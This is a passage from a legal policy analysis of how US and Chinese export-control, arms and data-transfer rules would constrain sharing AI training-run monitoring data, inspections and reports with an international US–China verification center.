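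The military-intelligence rule is the most likely to affect monitoring data. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a license for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, if the exporter knows the item is intended "entirely or in part" for a Chinese military-intelligence body. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. The rule names one Chinese body, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, and covers it anywhere in the world, including an officer it posts to Geneva. Inside China, the rule also covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of all the armed services. The Commerce Department invoked this rule in its June letter to Anthropic.

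Whether information is EAR99 or outside the EAR matters here. A training configuration is probably EAR99, so the company could send it to a civilian ministry but would need a license to send it to the Intelligence Bureau. A chip count is not technology, so it is outside the EAR and this rule does not stop the company from sending it to the bureau.

### What the company knows about the center

These rules depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly probable. The company has a good case that it knows of no military-intelligence recipient if the agreement gives China a single account, names the civilian ministry that holds it and forbids passing files to the armed forces. It could not make that case if the list of Chinese delegates included an officer of the Intelligence Bureau.

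An agreement that simply gave access to each member's "competent authorities" would be harder to judge. A government lawyer could point out that a member's intelligence agencies, some of which are military, are best able to spot cheating in a rival's AI program. The United States would surely show Chinese data to its own intelligence agencies. On that view, any company that reads the agreement is aware of a high probability that Chinese military intelligence will see the files.

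The company could reply that the rule concerns a particular item and its intended recipient. If a general expectation that governments share information were enough to trigger the rule, any EAR99 manual sold to a Chinese ministry would need a license, and BIS does not enforce the rule that way. This reading seems better for routine reports. It is weaker for a file mainly useful for judging military AI, and a company that deliberately avoided asking who holds the accounts could not rely on it. The drafters could remove much of the doubt by naming the recipients in the agreement.

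The center also has to consider what it knows about the recipient and the use, because passing a file to a member is a reexport by the center, and it would have access records of exactly who opened each file.

### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names companies, universities and other bodies that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides who goes on it. Each entry lists the items that require a license, which for most Chinese entries means everything subject to the EAR. Miller & Chevalier counted 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, then no changes in the first half of 2026.

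Some listed organizations would be obvious participants in AI verification. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI dangers in 2024, and BIS listed it a year later. The AI developer Zhipu is also on the list. If China temporarily assigned an engineer from the academy to the center, the company would have to ask whether the engineer was receiving files for the center or for the academy. A commitment not to report back to the academy would help, though BIS might doubt it.

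In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, a customer whose identity its staff knew and hid. BIS had listed the university in 2015 because of its supercomputers, which the US government linked to nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold it design tools under another organization's name. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". A company reporting openly to an international center is in a very different position, unless its staff learn that a member's account belongs to a listed university and say nothing.

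In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. That November, it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force as of early December 2026.

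Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, explains in its *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* how ownership stakes would be added up. If one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, the firm counts as restricted. If that firm owns half of a second firm, the second counts too, although the listed companies' combined indirect stake in it is only 25 percent. An exporter that knew a firm had a listed owner but could not determine the size of its stake would need a license.

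The Affiliates Rule would hardly affect an international center, which has no owners. It would matter if the agreement let Chinese cloud companies receive data directly, because the American sender would have to trace who owned each one. Kharon notes that even during the suspension, a company may not use an unlisted subsidiary as a front for its listed parent.

### Americans who work for the center

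An American analyst could break export law without exporting anything. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a US person to have a license to "support" either a Chinese military-intelligence body or, in specified circumstances, work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such a body. The service need not involve technology subject to the EAR.

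If the analyst wrote a briefing that combined chip counts, power readings and training dates, preparing it for the Intelligence Bureau might count as supporting military intelligence, even if each fact were outside the EAR. BIS reviews license applications for such support with a presumption of denial.

For this rule, US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. If the center were in New York, its Chinese analysts would be US persons while they worked there and would need American permission to brief Chinese military intelligence.

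US government employees and certain contractors may support a military-intelligence body as part of their official duties in a lawful program. An American whom the State Department lends to the center could probably use this exclusion if the work there was part of such a program, but an American whom the center hires directly could not. The agreement's drafters might therefore want the US government to supply the American staff, even though international organizations usually prefer staff who answer only to them.

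The rule dates from January 2021, when BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) implemented powers that Congress granted in 2018. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the rule to ordinary military users and to civilian intelligence agencies. The extension was not in force in August 2026. If BIS adopted it, naming a civilian recipient would not protect American staff when that recipient was an intelligence agency.

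### Failed rocket launches and the price of helping

The arms regulations have long required a license for assisting foreigners. The satellite makers Hughes and Loral both paid large penalties over their work with Chinese engineers, which also led Congress to tighten satellite controls.

In the 1990s, Western companies often launched satellites on Chinese Long March rockets because they were cheap. On January 26, 1995, a Long March carrying Apstar 2, a satellite built by Hughes, exploded about 50 seconds after liftoff. Hughes had lost another satellite on a Long March in 1992. Hughes engineers traced the 1995 failure to the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during the climb, and shared their findings with Chinese engineers. A Commerce Department official had approved this. The State Department later held that Commerce had no authority to approve it, because the findings could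 help China improve the rocket.

On February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B veered off course and hit a hillside near the Xichang launch site. The crash destroyed Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, and Chinese authorities reported six deaths. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover another launch, so Loral led a committee of outside experts that included Hughes engineers. Chinese engineers had blamed a broken connection in the rocket's guidance unit. In its draft report, the committee questioned whether they had proved this and suggested checking other parts of the unit. Loral sent the draft to China in May 1996 without a State Department license, then disclosed this to the U.S. government.

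The State Department relied on the Arms Export Control Act and the ITAR. Under these rules, helping a foreign person design, repair or improve a weapon or rocket is a "defense service" that needs approval. Loral settled in January 2002, agreeing to pay $14 million and spend $6 million on compliance. In December 2002, the department charged Hughes Electronics and Boeing Satellite Systems, which had taken over the Hughes satellite business, with 123 violations. They settled in March 2003 for $32 million, including compliance spending. Neither Loral nor Hughes faced criminal charges.

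A safety purpose did not protect the companies, even though rockets had fallen on villages and the insurers had good reason to want an outside opinion. Whatever made the Long March safer could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Approval from one department did not protect Hughes either, because authority was divided between departments, and the same division applies to AI test reports that contain arms data.

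The cases are a poorer guide to ordinary AI incidents. They ended in settlements, so no court decided how far the term "defense service" extends. They also involved rockets, which were on the US arms list, unlike general-purpose language models. Loral and Hughes told China what might be wrong with Chinese rockets, whereas most reports to an AI incident channel would describe the sender's own failures. A closer parallel would be American engineers telling a Chinese developer why its military drone software kept misidentifying targets. That would probably be a defense service, even if every fact they gave came from published research.

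### The Justice Department's rule on personal data

One more control depends on the recipient but is not part of export law. The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data about Americans, 28 CFR part 202, took effect in April 2025 and applies to China and five other countries. Its thresholds vary with the kind of data:

| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
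| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

Most monitoring data concerns machines, and the rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, even if it is a trade secret. The rule defines precise location as the position of a person or device to within 1,000 meters. It defines a US device as one that can store or send data and is linked to a US person, which can be a company. Without the exclusion, a register that placed 100,000 AI chips at an address in Texas might look like bulk location data. Because such a register does not show where any individual is, it is most likely outside the rule. A company should be more careful with staff access logs, which might combine the names, fingerprints and movements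 of everyone who enters a site.

Training data is the larger risk. An hour's worth could contain health records that the developer bought, or personal details of more than 100,000 people. The rule excludes data that is lawfully available to the public, which helps with text from open websites but not with purchased records. Unlike the EAR, which has a carve-out for encrypted data, the rule counts encrypted and anonymized records toward its thresholds.

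Model weights can raise the same problem. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data that the chatbot can reproduce, then knowingly sells access to people in China. The department treats the sale as a prohibited data transaction. Weight snapshots from such a model would contain the same records, although transferring them for free under a treaty would not be a sale.

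The strictest prohibition, on "data brokerage", covers sales, licensing and similar commercial transactions, and a compliance report is hard to describe as any of these. The rule also exempts official US government business and transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorizes. A binding agreement that specified which data companies must send would fit that exemption much better than a voluntary exchange between laboratories.

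## Exemptions for international inspection, and how a new one could be made

Foreign inspectors already visit American chemical plants without the owners having to apply for export licenses, under License Exception GOV (section 740.11 of the EAR). The exception also covers nuclear safeguards and US government programs with other countries. It does not mention AI, and BIS has not said how it would apply it to an AI agreement, so the applications below are interpretations of the text.

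### Equipment for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* allows exporters to send goods and software without a license to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or its field offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The same paragraph covers Euratom, which does similar work in Europe. The IAEA can take the equipment it receives to any country for inspections, provided the agency keeps control of the equipment and returns it to one of those offices when it is no longer needed.

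A similar paragraph for AI could let the international center take American power meters into Chinese data centers. Network taps would be harder to exempt, because the nuclear paragraph excludes the more strictly controlled encryption products, and a tap has to encrypt what it records.

The nuclear paragraph also does not cover technology, so a company can use it to send the IAEA a camera but not a technical description of a plant. One likely reason is that other agencies, mainly the Energy Department, control most nuclear technology, so BIS had little to exempt. If BIS copied the paragraph for AI, the center could receive monitoring equipment but none of the controlled information that companies would have to report.

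### What chemical weapons inspectors see and hear

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its paragraph in GOV does cover technology. It authorizes the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including:

- what foreign inspectors see of American equipment and facilities;
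- what people tell them, in the United States or abroad;
- what they learned in the United States and later apply elsewhere.

The last item matters because inspectors remember what they see. An inspector who has learned at an American plant how a chemical reactor is normally piped will use that knowledge when inspecting a plant in another country. Without the exemption, using it there could count as a reexport.

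The paragraph excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States. It also applies only if "the confidentiality of business information is strictly protected". The text does not specify what happens to a company if an inspector leaks its secrets. Under BIS's *Part 740*, anyone who uses a license exception certifies that all its conditions have been met. But a plant owner cannot control what an inspector does later. An AI version of the exemption should state that a company that acted in good faith stays protected.

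Adding the AI center to either paragraph would not be enough. Part 740 also limits which license exceptions exporters can use to send advanced AI chips, AI computers and the related technology to China. In the December 2025 text, the only part of GOV they could use for these items was paragraph (b), which covers the US government, so there was no exception for international inspectors. BIS deleted several license exceptions in November 2026, so a company would have to check the current list.

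### Reporting through a US government program

Paragraph (b) has four provisions that might cover the company's reports to the center.

| Provision | Who sends the data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(2)(ii), agency export | A US agency | A program with foreign governments or international organizations, authorized by law and under presidential control |
| (b)(2)(iii)(B), company export | The company | The same kind of program, plus a written authorization and a contract |
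| (b)(2)(iv), official request | The company | A written request or directive from the Defense or Energy Department |
| (b)(2)(vi), contract technology | The company | A contract with a US agency that provides for the technology |

The agency export fits best if the agreement makes the US government responsible for supplying the data. The company would give its network plan to the Commerce Department. This would not be an export, because the plan would stay in the United States with an American recipient. The department would then send the plan to the center as part of its own program.

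Whether GOV applies could depend on whom the agreement requires to report. The exemption does not cover an agency that is only a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government. If the agreement required the company to report and the department only forwarded the files, the exemption would probably not apply. If the agreement required the United States to report, the department would be meeting the government's own obligation.

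A government lawyer could also object that paragraph (b) bars exporters from shipping to an international organization to which the United States belongs, because such an organization is not a US agency. The only exception is for personal items for American representatives. But the agency-export provision expressly covers programs with international organizations. The two are consistent if paragraph (b) only prevents such an organization from claiming to be part of the US government. The department would want BIS to confirm that reading before sending anything sensitive.

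A company can export directly only if the agreement is in force or the arrangement is in operation. The head of the responsible department, or a delegate, must authorize the company in writing, and the authorization must name the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners. The company also needs a contract with a US agency to provide the items. If ten companies reported to the center, the government could feasibly manage the ten authorizations and ten contracts required. But the provision excludes anything that BIS controls to prevent the spread of chemical or biological weapons. A biology test report containing such technology would have to go through an agency.

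The provisions on official requests and contract technology are much shorter, and neither mentions a program authorized by law. On a literal reading, the Energy Department could direct a company in writing to send the center its network plan, and no further condition would apply. The department already tests AI models for nuclear risks, so it would be a natural choice to give that direction. BIS might object that a two-line provision was never meant to support regular reporting to a body with Chinese members.

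A company's engineers would not usually count as government staff. GOV treats contractors as part of an agency only if they work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. BIS's *Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations for the Use of License Exceptions* (2017) gives the examples of three scientists processing crop data at the US embassy in Malaysia, who qualify, and a firm studying windmill sites in Kenya for a US agency, which does not. An American contractor analyzing monitoring data at the US mission in Geneva would probably qualify, but a consulting firm doing the same work in its own office would not.

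### What GOV cannot authorize

License Exception GOV does not let an agency make an export that a statute or another agency's rules prohibit. It cannot authorize the release of arms data controlled under the ITAR or nuclear technology controlled under Part 810, because BIS has no jurisdiction over either.

A license exception may not solve the problem of military recipients either. License exceptions mainly remove requirements that come from the control list and the destination country. Part 744 determines whether an exception is available for rules based on the recipient or the use. No license exception applies to the rule against Americans supporting Chinese military intelligence, although that rule has its own exclusion for US officials.

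A future control on models could also limit the use of GOV. If BIS put advanced models in its temporary category, 0Y521, only GOV's agency-export provision would still be available for them. A company could no longer send weight snapshots directly, even with a contract and written authorization. BIS could choose to create a separate exception for the new entry.

### Would a political agreement be enough?

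Governments often make political agreements, which are promises without legal force, because they are faster than treaties. The September 2026 understanding between the United States and China looks like one. GOV does not require a treaty, because it covers an "arrangement" as well as an agreement. Diplomats commonly use "arrangement" for non-binding documents, and under GOV an arrangement only has to be in operation.

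The harder condition is that the program must be "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". "Other means" probably refers to means other than export licensing, such as directing the agency that runs the program. An American reporting program could meet that condition even though the President does not control the center.

The first half requires an agency to have some legal authority for the work. BIS has written into GOV that NASA's Space Act Agreements, which are contracts made under the agency's founding law, meet both conditions. Nobody has made such a finding for AI monitoring, and Congress has not passed a law setting up a monitoring program with China. An agency could rely on a general power to cooperate with foreign governments, but a cautious company would ask for a written finding like the one for NASA.

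Such a finding can achieve little when Congress objects. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China except under special conditions, so a Space Act Agreement with a Chinese agency might satisfy the wording of GOV and still be unlawful.

A political agreement could therefore support a modest exchange today. If a US official used the new incident channel to explain a testing method to a Chinese counterpart, the agency-export provision would probably cover any technology in the message. Monthly reports from private companies would need a firmer legal basis.

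### A center with China as a member

GOV also has a paragraph for "cooperating governments", meaning the governments in Country Group A:1 (a list of US partners) plus Singapore and Taiwan. An international civil body can qualify too, but only if every member government does. BIS explained in 2017 that the European Space Agency qualifies because exporters could use GOV to supply any of its members directly. The United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify, because some of their members are not cooperating governments.

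China is not a cooperating government, so its membership alone would disqualify the center. Giving China fewer votes or keeping its staff away from sensitive files would not help, because the test depends only on who the members are. The United States and its partners could set up a separate body to examine the detailed data and send only its verdicts to the full center, but China would then have to trust a body made up of its rivals.

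Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule added license requirements for advanced AI chips and related technology going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American-owned recipients. A company might therefore need a license to send a center in Singapore data that it could send to Switzerland without one.

### Standards work as a model

The exclusion for standards work, in section 734.10, depends on why someone is releasing the technology rather than who receives it. After BIS added the Chinese company Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, American engineers began to withdraw from technical meetings because they were unsure whether they could speak in front of Huawei's staff. BIS issued a first version of the exclusion in 2020 and broadened it in 2022 and 2024.

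Information within the exclusion is not subject to the EAR, so the Entity List and the rule on sending items to military-intelligence bodies don't apply to it. The separate rule against Americans supporting such bodies still applies, because it also covers help that involves no item subject to the EAR. BIS accepted the exclusion even though companies it considers dangerous take part in the standards work, because it wanted American engineers to help write the standards. An AI exemption could be justified in a similar way, since the United States would release some information in return for more valuable evidence about Chinese training runs.

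The existing exclusion might cover some monitoring data, because BIS defines standards work to include applying a standard and procedures for assessing conformity with it. If the center published a technical standard for training runs, and a company sent in its EAR99 training configuration to show that it complied, the company could argue that it released the file for standards work. BIS could reply that the exclusion is meant for people who write standards and test products, not for arms control.

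The exclusion is narrow in any case. The standard must be public or meant for publication, and BIS limits the exclusion to EAR99 information, information controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, some encryption technology, and a few spacecraft items. A network plan that counted as technology for a listed computer would not qualify.

### Individual licenses

If no exemption applies, a company can ask BIS for an individual license. A license can authorize transfers that license exceptions don't, including some to recipients restricted under part 744. The State, Defense and Energy Departments can also review the application. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide the case or refer it to the President. Licenses normally last four years, so a single license could cover 48 monthly reports if BIS agreed to describe the data by type.

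A license application to send AI chip designs to China would probably fail. But BIS has become more flexible about finished chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The conditions in the Federal Register include capping shipments to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States, and requiring the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

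That policy covers "commodities", meaning goods, so a Chinese buyer may have a better chance of receiving a chip than the technical drawings for it. But BIS could write a similar policy for monitoring data. The policy might promise to approve applications that use the center's standard forms and name a civilian recipient, and to judge other applications case by case. Companies would still have to apply, but they would know in advance what BIS would accept.

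### A BIS rule, a statute or a treaty

BIS could quickly create an exemption by amending the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act frees it from the usual duty to ask for public comments first. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday, with comments due 60 days later. BIS could add an AI paragraph to GOV in the same way, although Congress could vote to disapprove the change.

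BIS can withdraw an exemption just as quickly, because Part 740 allows it to revise, suspend or revoke any license exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt a reporting system that an American agency could shut down at any time.

Informal guidance is even weaker, so a company should not rely on an advisory letter alone for years of monthly reporting. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. Companies built data centers on that basis. The November rule restricted the practice, and Morrison Foerster reports that data centers already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license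 or "face future export restrictions."

A statute would last longer than a BIS rule, since BIS could not repeal it. Congress could also cover arms data, nuclear technology and export controls in one law, which BIS has no power to do. A statute could also protect data that companies give to the government from public disclosure. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Trade secrets are already exempt, but the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention added a specific exemption for information that companies provide under the convention. AI companies would probably want a similar exemption.

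A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and even an approved treaty might not change export law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally but do not become enforceable domestic law until Congress implements them. If an AI treaty were one of these, the United States could be obliged to give China a report that US law still barred an American company from sending.

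Some limits on AI might require Congress's approval anyway. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the government may not agree to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with approval from Congress. A cap on training AI models might count as a limit on armaments if it covered the Pentagon's models as well as civilian ones, though a cap on civilian models alone would not obviously count.

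### The Senate's conditions of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to what senators might demand. The United States signed it in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until April 1997. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes 13 hearings and a vote that supporters postponed in 1996 because they were unsure of winning. The final vote was 74 to 26, seven votes more than the required two-thirds.

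The resolution that the U.S. Senate (1997) passed attached 28 conditions. Several would translate easily to AI.

| Condition | What the Senate required | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5, intelligence | Procedures to protect sources before the OPCW receives US intelligence | Removing clues about sources from tips on hidden Chinese data centers |
| 7, export controls | The President certifies that the convention does not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls | Chip controls on China stay in place |
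| 16, business secrets | If a harmful leak occurs, the OPCW waives the offender's immunity or loses half of the annual US contribution | Penalties for leaking a company's network plan |
| 18, samples | No sample collected in the United States goes to a foreign laboratory | Logs and weight snapshots stay in the United States |
| 28, searches | Officials get a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection | The same for data centers |

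Condition 7 did not prevent the OPCW paragraph in GOV, although its wording seems to rule out any new exemption. The Senate wanted to keep controls on trade in chemicals and production technology, and an exemption that lets an inspector look at a plant does not let anyone buy the technology inside it. The same reasoning would support a narrow AI exemption, especially if BIS, rather than the treaty, determined its wording. A treaty clause requiring each state to remove "all legal obstacles" to sharing would be much harder to reconcile with condition 7.

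Condition 18 would have the greatest effect on AI. A document from the U.S. Congress records the President's certification that no American sample would leave the country for analysis. A weight snapshot is the closest AI equivalent of a chemical sample, since it is part of what is being inspected rather than a description of it. If the Senate insisted on the same condition, any rerun of an hour of American training would have to take place in the United States. China could make the same demand, and each country would then need a cluster on its own territory that the other side's experts trusted.

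Condition 16 offers companies limited reassurance. Another condition capped the annual US contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, so withholding half would have cost the organization at most $12.5 million a year at first. A leaked chip design could be worth far more than that. The threat to waive an inspector's immunity may be the stronger deterrent, provided an American court can still reach the inspector.

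### A model paragraph for AI

An AI paragraph in GOV could adapt the OPCW's paragraph and add the Senate's main concerns. In outline, it might contain the following.

| Part | Proposed content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Covers exports, reexports and releases for official inspections under a named AI agreement |
| Site visits | Covers technology that accepted inspectors see or hear at a declared site, and their use of it in later inspections |
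| Reports | Covers cluster-design information on published standard forms |
| Equipment | Covers monitoring equipment that stays under the center's effective control |
| Exclusions | Chip design and production technology; logs, weight snapshots and hardware taken from a US site |
| Recipients | Only named staff of the center; members receive totals and verdicts |
| Confidentiality | The center protects business information, and a leak does not make a company liable if it followed the rules |
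| Withdrawal | BIS gives 90 days' notice, except in an emergency |

BIS would also have to amend other parts of the EAR. It would need to add the paragraph to the short list of exceptions that apply to AI technology going to China. To let monitoring equipment into Chinese supercomputers, it would have to change the supercomputer rule, which allows no license exceptions. It would also have to explain how the military-intelligence rule applies to inspectors, because a company would struggle to rule out that a Chinese inspector will talk to the army after returning home.

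The limit on recipients is deliberately strict. The center's Chinese analysts could read a company's standard forms, but the Chinese government would receive conclusions rather than files. China would have to accept this, and the United States would have to accept the same limit for Chinese data.

### Testing the paragraph on a site visit

Suppose five inspectors, one of them Chinese, spend two days at the company's 100,000-chip cluster. On the first morning they count 12,500 servers. They don't need the exemption for this, because a server count isn't technology.

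That afternoon the inspectors open a server and see how its cooling plate sits on the chips. An engineer explains why the network connects some groups of servers more closely than others. Some of this may be controlled technology, and the site-visit provision covers both what the inspectors see and what the engineer says. The Chinese inspector sketches the network in a notebook. Taking the sketch to Beijing would be an export that the provision doesn't cover, so the notebook stays with the center and the inspector takes home only the agreed form.

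On the second day, the inspectors want to compare the declared run with the chip logs. The logs cannot leave the site under the paragraph, but the inspectors can read them on a computer there. They also ask to take one chip away and scan it for hidden circuits. The company refuses, because the exclusions cover hardware as well as data. A laboratory in the United States could do the scan instead, but the inspectors would need the chip's design files to judge the scan, and the paragraph excludes those too. The company would have to apply for an individual license and would have little chance of getting one.

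Inspectors can therefore count the site's chips, check whether the network roughly matches the declaration and see whether the logs look consistent, but they cannot prove that the chips record their activity accurately. Chinese officials would be right to see this as a serious gap, though they would probably protect their own chip designs just as closely.

The Chinese inspector will also remember the engineer's explanation after returning home. Under the model paragraph, the inspector may use it at the next data center but not in a job at a Chinese chip company. The United States could do little to enforce that restriction. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance, and an AI agreement could do the same.

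### Bills in Congress

Congress is mostly moving toward tighter controls on China. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and that leaders could release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but these measures were not yet law as of December 5.

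The Chip Security Act is the one closest to AI monitoring. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it among three bills under consideration for inclusion in the defense bill. The act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips abroad, through inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

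The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. That criticism applies equally to an international agreement, which would need some visits at short notice.

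The act could produce the kind of location records an international center needs, and those records are probably outside the EAR. But it covers only chips in foreign countries, so China would learn nothing from it about American data centers. Its purpose is to catch smuggling to China, and American officials might be reluctant to show Beijing what they can and can't detect.

The AI Overwatch Act, also part of the package, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. BIS can waive its own rules but not a statute, so unless Congress included an exception for verification, a trusted cluster on Chinese soil would have to use older American chips or Chinese ones. Drafters have very little time left to add such an exception to this year's bill.

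The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over the use of American chips through the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, and its prospects in the Senate are unclear. BIS has since regulated some of the same activity through its November rule. The bill could still matter if Chinese analysts ran checks remotely on a trusted cluster in the United States. Wiley notes that BIS has traditionally not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they don't download it or receive controlled technology. With broader authority, BIS could require a license for the remote session itself.

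The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A domestic ban alone would not let any company send data to China. But if Congress gave the new department the power to run monitoring programs with other countries, those programs would be "authorized by law", and the department could itself send the data under License Exception GOV.

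## The export and data laws of China and US allies

Like the United States, China controls exports of technical information, but its data-security and secrecy laws also restrict facts because they are sensitive, even if they contain no technical information. A chip count could therefore be the hardest item for a Chinese company to send abroad, while an American company with a similar cluster can probably send one to Beijing without a license, because nobody can build a chip from it. The explanations below of how these laws would apply to an international center are interpretations of the legal texts, not official rulings.

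### China's two export-control systems

China controls technology exports through two systems that only partly overlap, as 刘, 蒋 and colleagues explain in *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), a law firm's guide for AI companies expanding abroad. The Export Control Law mainly covers dual-use and military items. A separate system under foreign-trade law uses a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license.

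The National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) defines controlled items to include "technical materials and other data related to the items". This definition may be wider than the American test of "required" technology. An exporter needs a license even for an unlisted item if it knows or should know that the export may endanger China's national security or interests.

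China's Export Control Law also counts it as an export when a Chinese citizen or organization gives a controlled item, including information, to a foreigner. This applies anywhere in the world, according to *Understanding China's Export Control Law* by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service. If a Chinese analyst at a center in Switzerland explained a controlled Chinese cluster design to a Swiss colleague, the analyst could need a Chinese license.

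Detailed rules for dual-use items are in the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024). They cover transfers through cooperation and assistance as well as trade, so the operator could not escape them by reporting for free. The Commerce Ministry grants two main kinds of license:

- a single-item license, for one export to one end user within a year;
- a general license, for repeated exports over up to three years.

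Three years of monthly reports would take 36 single-item licenses or one general license. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, so an operator using single-item licenses would have to apply for its March report in January. A general license requires a record of exporting the same items, which a company reporting for the first time would not have. End users must promise not to pass the item to a third party without the ministry's permission, so the center would need that permission to forward a licensed file to Washington.

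An operator that exported without a license and earned nothing would face a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or about $74,000 to $735,000. The authorities can order it to suspend business in serious cases, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The Chinese regulation treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland, so sending a controlled file from Beijing to a center there would be an export. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a center there would have the disadvantages of a foreign location for both sides.

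### The catalogue and the October 2026 draft

China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies dates from 2001. Companies cannot export the technologies it prohibits and need a license to export those it restricts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The July 2025 version, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans exports of security technology that protects state secrets in government, finance, industry and research. A cluster operator with customers in those sectors would have to remove any description of such technology from its logs before sending them abroad.

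China's procedure for exporting restricted technology suits commercial deals. A company first applies for preliminary approval through its provincial commerce department, and may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party until it has that approval. It then signs a contract and submits it with an application for the export license. A company reporting under a treaty might have no contract to submit.

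The operator could argue that it needs no license, since the underlying regulation defines a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. A compliance report is not trade or investment, but officials could answer that exchanging technical data under an international agreement is technical cooperation.

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control catalogue, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries would ban exports of core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive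 national data, and of agents that serve national defense, core government work or key information infrastructure. They would also restrict exports of design technology for AI chips built in layers or with several pieces in one package.

*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministries could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are over that size. A parameter threshold would treat weight snapshots differently from the American threshold that BIS deleted in November, which depended on the amount of training. A model usually has the same number of parameters throughout training, so the Chinese control could cover every snapshot from the run.

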